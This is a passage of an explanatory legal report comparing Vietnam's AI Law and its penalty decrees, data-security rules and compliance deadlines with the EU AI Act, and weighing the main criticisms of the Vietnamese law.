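Four other decrees from 2026 overlap with AI. At the exchange rate that the newspaper Nhan Dan used, VND 200 million is about US$7,600.

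| Decree | Field | Highest fine | Likely reach over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174 | Telecommunications and information technology | VND 50 million for content on social media | False or harmful content, however made |
| 330 | Cybersecurity and personal data | VND 200 million for cybersecurity violations; VND 3 billion or more for data violations | False content, copyright and misuse of personal data |
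| 401 | Digital technology industry | VND 200 million | Mainly AI products as software, not duties under the AI Law |
| 415 | Science and technology | VND 100 million | Sandbox trials |

Decree 330 is the most important of these for deepfakes. In May 2026, Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Public Security wanted tougher rules on false images and information made with AI. The final text, the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026), sets fines of VND 10–20 million for individuals who create or share fake information that affects security and order, and double that for organisations. The articles on false information do not mention AI, so they apply equally to a deepfake and a doctored photograph. Another article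 sets the same range of fines for using AI to copy or exploit original works in breach of intellectual property rules.

The same decree sets much higher fines for misusing personal data. A company that unlawfully transfers personal data abroad can be fined up to 5% of its previous year's revenue. An AI developer could therefore be fined far more for mishandling its training data than for failing to label its product's output.

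Nhan Dan's *Viet Nam sets fines up to 50 million VND for fake news* appears to describe Decree 174. From 1 July 2026, the measure sets fines of VND 20–30 million for sharing fabricated or defamatory content on social media, and VND 30–50 million for false information that causes public panic or disrupts state agencies.

None of these fines clearly covers a missing label. If the soft-drink advertisement is accurate and the singer consented, an agency that leaves out the label breaches Article 11 but spreads no false claim about the drink. Decree 330's fines for inaccurate product information could apply if the advertisement also contained false claims about the drink. Under the same decree, a breach of duties in another specialised field falls under that field's own penalty decree, so a future AI penalty decree would probably govern missing labels.

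The Digital Technology Industry Law once contained Vietnam's AI rules, but the AI Law repealed them before the Government issued Decree 401. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) describes the decree's fines for withholding data from the industry's database, obstructing lawful technology work and knowingly helping others commit banned acts in the industry. The last of these might apply to a company that supplies AI software for such an act. The decree takes effect on 22 December 2026, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026).

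Decree 415, issued on 19 November, comes closer to enforcing part of the AI Law. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định* (2026) reports that the decree covers breaches of sandbox rules, with fines of up to VND 100 million for trials that have serious consequences. These fines should apply to AI trials too, because Article 21 of the AI Law places AI sandboxes under the general law on science, technology and innovation.

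None of these official announcements or law-firm guides reports that anyone has been fined or ordered to suspend or recall a system under the AI Law.

### The Law on Data Security

The Law on Data Security, which the National Assembly passed in late 2026, will add further duties when it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026), the law ranks data from Level 1 to Level 5 by the harm a security failure could cause. Stricter rules start at Level 3, which includes data whose exposure or loss could seriously harm people or organisations.

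Anyone who develops or deploys AI with such data must obtain training data lawfully and guard against data poisoning (tampering with data to corrupt a system's behaviour). Systems that plan and decide by themselves must work within defined limits and keep security logs, and people must be able to suspend them. If poisoning compromises a system and directly threatens national security, the authorities may require a correction within 72 hours.

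These duties depend on the data, not on whether a system is on Decision 33's high-risk list. The X-ray tool is low-risk under the AI Law, but if its patient records reach Level 3, its developer and the hospital would have to meet the rules on training data. An autonomous system that handles such data would also need human control.

### When the duties begin

New systems have had to comply with the AI Law since 1 March 2026, at least where the necessary rules existed. Article 35 gives systems already in operation by then 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance. The authorities can still suspend an older system during that time if they find it risks serious harm.

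It is less clear whether this grace period covers labelling. VCI Legal states that the visible-labelling duty applied with no grace period from 1 May, when Decree 142 took effect, although MLex reports that the Government did not release the text until 7 May. However, Article 35 of the law gives providers and deployers of older systems time to meet their obligations under the law, and it does not exclude those in Article 11. Because a law outranks a decree, the provider of an image generator launched in 2025 could argue that it has until March 2027 to add machine-readable marks.

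Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026) reported on 2 July that Deputy Prime Minister Hồ Quốc Dũng had signed Decision 33, about six weeks before it took effect. The decision has separate transitional rules for the systems on its list, and its grace periods also cover listed systems launched within six months after 15 August 2026. A company that launches an exam-marking system in November 2026 therefore gets no extra time under Article 35, but can use the decision's transitional rules.

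| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | The AI Law takes effect for new systems |
| 1 May 2026 | Decree 142 takes effect, including its rules on labelling and incidents |
| 30 June 2026 | Transition notices are due for systems in operation before 1 March 2026 |
| 1 July 2026 | New fines for false content on social media begin |
| 15 August 2026 | Decision 33's list of high-risk systems takes effect |
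| 28 August 2026 | The AI portal opens |
| 22 December 2026 | Decree 401 takes effect |
| 15 February 2027 | The six-month launch window in Decision 33's transitional rules closes |
| 1 March 2027 | Article 35's grace period ends for older systems outside health, education and finance |
| 1 July 2027 | The Law on Data Security takes effect |
| 1 September 2027 | Article 35's grace period ends for older systems in health, education and finance |

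## How does the law differ from the EU AI Act, and which criticisms hold?

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sorts AI systems by risk and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Its bans, in Article 5, have applied since February 2025, and its duties on model makers, in Articles 51 to 55, since August 2025. Article 50, on disclosing chatbots and deepfakes, has generally applied since 2 August 2026. The duties on high-risk systems have not started, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up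 national supervision and assessment. The existing bans and the duties on general-purpose models were not deferred, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

Vietnam's high-risk duties therefore start before the EU's. Under Decision 33, even the systems with the longest grace period must comply before 1 September 2027, three months before the EU's first high-risk deadline.

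| Matter | EU AI Act | Vietnam's AI Law |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Mostly named practices, such as social scoring (Art. 5) | Mostly harmful purposes (Art. 7) |
| High-risk systems | Eight areas of use, plus AI in regulated products (Art. 6, Annexes I and III) | 46 entries in six sectors (Arts 9 and 13, Decision 33) |
| General-purpose models | Duties on their makers (Arts 51–55) | No specific duties |
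| Conformity assessment | Self-assessment for most stand-alone systems, outside bodies for many products (Art. 43) | Self-assessment for 40 entries, outside certification for six (Art. 13) |
| Compensation for victims | No rules in the Act | Deployers of high-risk systems pay first (Art. 29) |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Art. 99) | Not yet set (Art. 29) |
| Regulators | National authorities must be independent (Art. 70) | A ministry that answers to the Government (Art. 30) |
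| Explanation of individual decisions | A right for many high-risk systems (Art. 86) | No such right |

### What each law bans

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A French school therefore could not use cameras that score how bored or anxious each pupil looks. In LuatVietnam's text of Decision 33, such cameras fall under an education entry that covers monitoring learners with biometric data, including data on their emotions. A company could assess the cameras itself, notify the ministry and sell them in Vietnam.

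The same entry covers frequent automatic alerts about pupils' attention that cause psychological distress or infringe their privacy. This is a strange description of a product that the law permits, and Article 7 would prohibit a system that exploited children's vulnerabilities to harm them. Decision 33 has no entry for systems that read employees' emotions.

The two laws also differ on classifying people by ethnicity or religion. Article 5(1)(g) of the EU Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to infer a person's race or religious beliefs. The ban exempts some law-enforcement uses and does not cover a system that guesses religion from names or addresses, though data-protection and discrimination law still apply. Decision 33 lets officials base administrative measures on systems that infer ethnicity or religion from any kind of data, if an outside organisation certifies the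 systems. The certifier checks matters such as data quality and human oversight, but not whether the state should classify people by religion.

The EU now has a more specific rule on sexual deepfakes than Vietnam. Its ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. It covers systems meant to make non-consensual explicit images, as well as systems that foreseeably make them and lack reasonable safeguards. *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026) quoted Jeff Nijsse, a lecturer at RMIT University in Hanoi, as saying that systems capable of making such images violated Vietnam's law while Europe was still debating a ban. Article 7 of Vietnam's law does not clearly support his reading, because it concerns what a system is for, not everything it could produce.

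### How the high-risk lists differ

Annex III of the EU Act covers employment, law enforcement and migration. Decision 33 has no entry for hiring or migration, although Nong's *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence* names recruitment as a high-risk use. Conventus Law notes that existing rules against discrimination, notably in the Labour Code, still apply. An applicant unfairly rejected by software might be able to rely on those rules, but the AI Law's data-quality duties for high-risk systems would not apply to the software.

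Policing appears in Vietnam's rules only in narrow forms, such as airport security and real-time biometric identification at transport hubs. The EU bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack, and generally requires prior approval from a court or independent authority. In Vietnam, a facial recognition system at a railway station is high-risk only if the authorities act on its results without an officer verifying them. Even then, the provider may carry out the assessment itself.

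Human review has less effect on whether a system is high-risk in the EU than in Vietnam. Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts some Annex III systems that do minor or preparatory work, but never those that profile people. The bank's credit-scoring system in the earlier example would therefore be high-risk in the EU even if a loan officer had to approve each loan.

Vietnam's list goes further in aviation, because the EU Act leaves most AI in aircraft to separate aviation law.

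### Assessment, liability and regulators

MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* contrasts Vietnam's self-classification with the outside assessments that the EU requires for many high-risk systems. This overstates the difference, because Article 43 of the EU Act lets providers assess most stand-alone systems themselves. The two laws differ more on products. The X-ray tool would usually need an outside assessment in the EU as a medical device, while Vietnam's AI Law treats it as low-risk.

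Article 29 of Vietnam's law makes the deployer of a high-risk system pay compensation even if it followed the rules. The EU Act does not deal with compensation, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Victims in the EU rely on national law and on product liability rules, which will explicitly cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Rohit Kumar, who heads a company that helps others build compliant AI, was therefore wrong about both laws when he told Le that Vietnam's liability rules depend on fault and the EU's on harm.

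The two laws differ more clearly on fines. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* gives the EU maximum as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, while Vietnam still has no scale of fines for breaches of the AI Law itself.

Vietnam's regulator is also less independent. The Ministry of Science and Technology supervises the AI industry and also helps promote it, which MediaLaws warns may blur the line between regulation and industrial policy. The law requires only the organisations that assess and audit AI to be independent. The EU's arrangement is not completely separate from politics either, since its AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which also promotes AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expanded the office's enforcement role.

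### The gap for general-purpose models

The EU Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Model makers must generally document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The maker must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and hacking.

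Vietnam has no equivalent of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, and Decree 142 classifies AI systems but not the models behind them. Suppose a foreign laboratory releases a powerful model for anyone to download, and a firm in Hanoi uses it to build a travel chatbot. The firm must classify the chatbot, but the laboratory has only a developer's general duties on safety and incidents. The AI Law does not specifically require the laboratory to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon, or to share any test results with the Hanoi firm.

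If the laboratory offered its own chatbot in Vietnam, it would also have a provider's duties. But Decision 33 does not list general chatbots, so the chatbot would probably be medium-risk and need no conformity assessment, however capable its model was.

This gap may matter less as long as the leading laboratories also sell in Europe, where they have to document their models. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) suggests that banks and hospitals use the documentation template from the EU's voluntary code when questioning suppliers. A supplier could still refuse, and the buyer would then have to test the system more or use it less.

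### Did Vietnam copy the EU?

JURIST's *Vietnam implements sweeping AI law* (2026) reported that the law "largely mirrors" the EU Act, and Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* described much of its conceptual content as "lifted" from the Act. The basic structure supports this, since both laws have providers and deployers, risk levels and conformity assessments. Both also require machine-readable marks, labels on deepfakes and disclosure of chatbots.

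The two laws define an AI system in nearly identical terms, although the EU's definition follows the OECD's. The EU definition says that a system "may" adapt after deployment, but VGP's translation of the Vietnamese law makes the ability to adapt a requirement. Read literally, the translation would exclude a credit-scoring model that never changes after launch. The Government does not seem to read the definition this way, because Decision 33 lists systems regardless of whether they adapt. Baker McKenzie warned of "many discrepancies and vague issues" despite the similar terms.

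The content of the rules is much less similar. Vietnam left out the duties on model makers, several of the EU's named bans and the right to an explanation. It added a separate developer role, rules on compensation and a large programme of state support. MediaLaws also notes that Vietnam's sandbox can lead to exemptions from some duties, while the EU's sandbox mainly helps companies comply.

Vietnam's law is stricter than the EU Act about some ordinary products. The EU Act generally requires only a disclosure for a customer-service chatbot, but if the chatbot is medium-risk under Vietnam's law, its provider must also prepare a dossier and notify the ministry before launch.

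The claim that Vietnam copied the EU AI Act fits the 2025 draft better than the final law. Digital Watch's *Vietnam unveils draft AI law inspired by EU model* described a bill with four risk levels and duties on general-purpose models, but the drafters later dropped both.

### The ministry's case for the law

The ministry presents the law as a way to develop AI safely. Le quotes Minister Nguyen Manh Hung as telling the Assembly, "We can't let AI freely develop outside of a legal framework." According to Lao Dong's *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation*, self-assessment and checks after launch are meant to balance control with innovation. MediaLaws says a formal law could make Vietnam a more credible trading partner for the EU and more predictable for investors as it competes with Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

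The notification procedure fits this argument because companies do not have to wait for official approval. The minister's other main principle, that people must make the final decisions in matters important to society, fits the law less well. Decision 33 allows some systems to make final decisions on loans or support for ethnic minorities without a person approving each one, although people must still be able to intervene.

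### Objections that the later rules answered

Much of the early criticism was about missing details. The Shiv's *Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* listed gaps in 13 areas, including the risk criteria, the definition of a serious incident and the reporting deadlines. Decree 142 and Decision 33 filled many of these gaps. Nguyen Duc Lam, an adviser at the Institute of Policy Studies in Hanoi, told Le that the law was deliberately broad so that the rules could keep up with AI, but he doubted that they would keep up.

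BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to the draft decree in February. It said the six-day consultation, which included a weekend, was too short. The final rules met some of its requests.

| BSA's objection to the draft | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Only 24 hours to report incidents in high-risk systems | Answered: 72 hours for emergencies, five working days for others |
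| Machine-readable marks should not apply to text or software code | Answered: they cover only audio, images and video |
| Providers and deployers would both report the same incident | Mostly answered: the provider reports, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider |
| Medium-risk systems should not need incident reports | Rejected: the rules cover every risk level |
| Companies should be able to notify the ministry at or after launch | Rejected: the law requires notice before launch |

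BSA argued that the AI Law itself requires incident reports only for high-risk systems, but this reading is weak because Article 12 covers serious incidents in any AI system. BSA also asked for at least 12 to 18 months to comply after the Government issued the detailed rules. Listed systems already in use got about six months after Decision 33 took effect, or about a year in health, education and finance.

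### Objections that still stand

Two days before the law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents companies such as Amazon and Google, asked for an 18-month moratorium. Vietnam went ahead anyway. The EU later postponed its own high-risk rules, partly because assessment arrangements were not ready. That gives the request some support, since the supply of licensed assessors in Vietnam was also uncertain in May 2026.

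It also remains unclear how the local-presence rule applies to cross-border services, as Tilleke & Gibbins noted in June. Kashyap answers that if a foreign supplier is hard to reach, the regulator can hold responsible the Vietnamese bank or hospital that uses the system. This would not help with a foreign app that people in Vietnam use directly at home, because there is no local deployer.

Nong's main concern is for people affected by automated decisions, because the law gives them no right to an explanation, to object or to have a person review the decision. Decision 33 adds no such rights, and the law firms' summaries of Decree 142 do not mention any. Nong also criticises the law for leaving ethical duties mostly to the public sector and for not settling when companies may train AI on copyrighted works.

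The law's broad bans on false content raise concerns about free expression. Two lawyers, Thu Minh Le and Alex Do, said the bans' "intentional broadness" gives authorities extensive powers. In December 2025, Vietnam sentenced the Berlin-based journalist Le Trung Khoa in absentia to 17 years in prison for posts against the government. The indictment cited deepfakes of Party and government leaders. The authorities did not need the AI Law for this case, which came before it took effect, but Article 7 now also bans using AI for anything that other laws prohibit, including speech offences.

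Vietnam has already used those offences widely. Human Rights Watch's *Vietnam* counted at least 124 people convicted between 2018 and February 2025 under Article 331 of the penal code, which covers abusing "democratic freedoms". It found only 28 reported convictions under the previous version from 2011 to 2017. In Tech Policy Press' *Vietnam Tightens Online Speech Controls as Cyber Law Takes Effect*, a representative of the rights group ARTICLE 19 warned that broad cybersecurity provisions can restrict legitimate political speech. Neither group was discussing the AI Law, so their evidence about Vietnam's use of similar powers doesn't establish how it will use Article 7.

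The security exemption has a parallel in the EU Act, which exempts systems used exclusively for defence or national security. But the EU Act clearly covers ordinary policing, whereas Vietnam's law leaves this unclear because it does not define "security". Article 7 mentions national security and public order separately, and Decision 33 includes some enforcement systems, which suggests that ordinary policing is not exempt. MediaLaws raises particular concerns about predictive policing, meaning forecasts of where crime will happen or who will commit it. Decision 33 does not specifically list it, so if the exemption does not apply, the main safeguard might be the impact assessment that Article 27 requires from state agencies.

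Finally, Nong questions whether regulators have the expertise, money and coordination to enforce the law. The AI portal now lets them collect notices and incident reports, but it does not stop providers from understating a system's risk to avoid stricter rules, a problem that MediaLaws identifies. A provider that wrongly classifies its system as low-risk does not have to notify the ministry, so officials may not learn that the system exists until someone complains or it causes harm.
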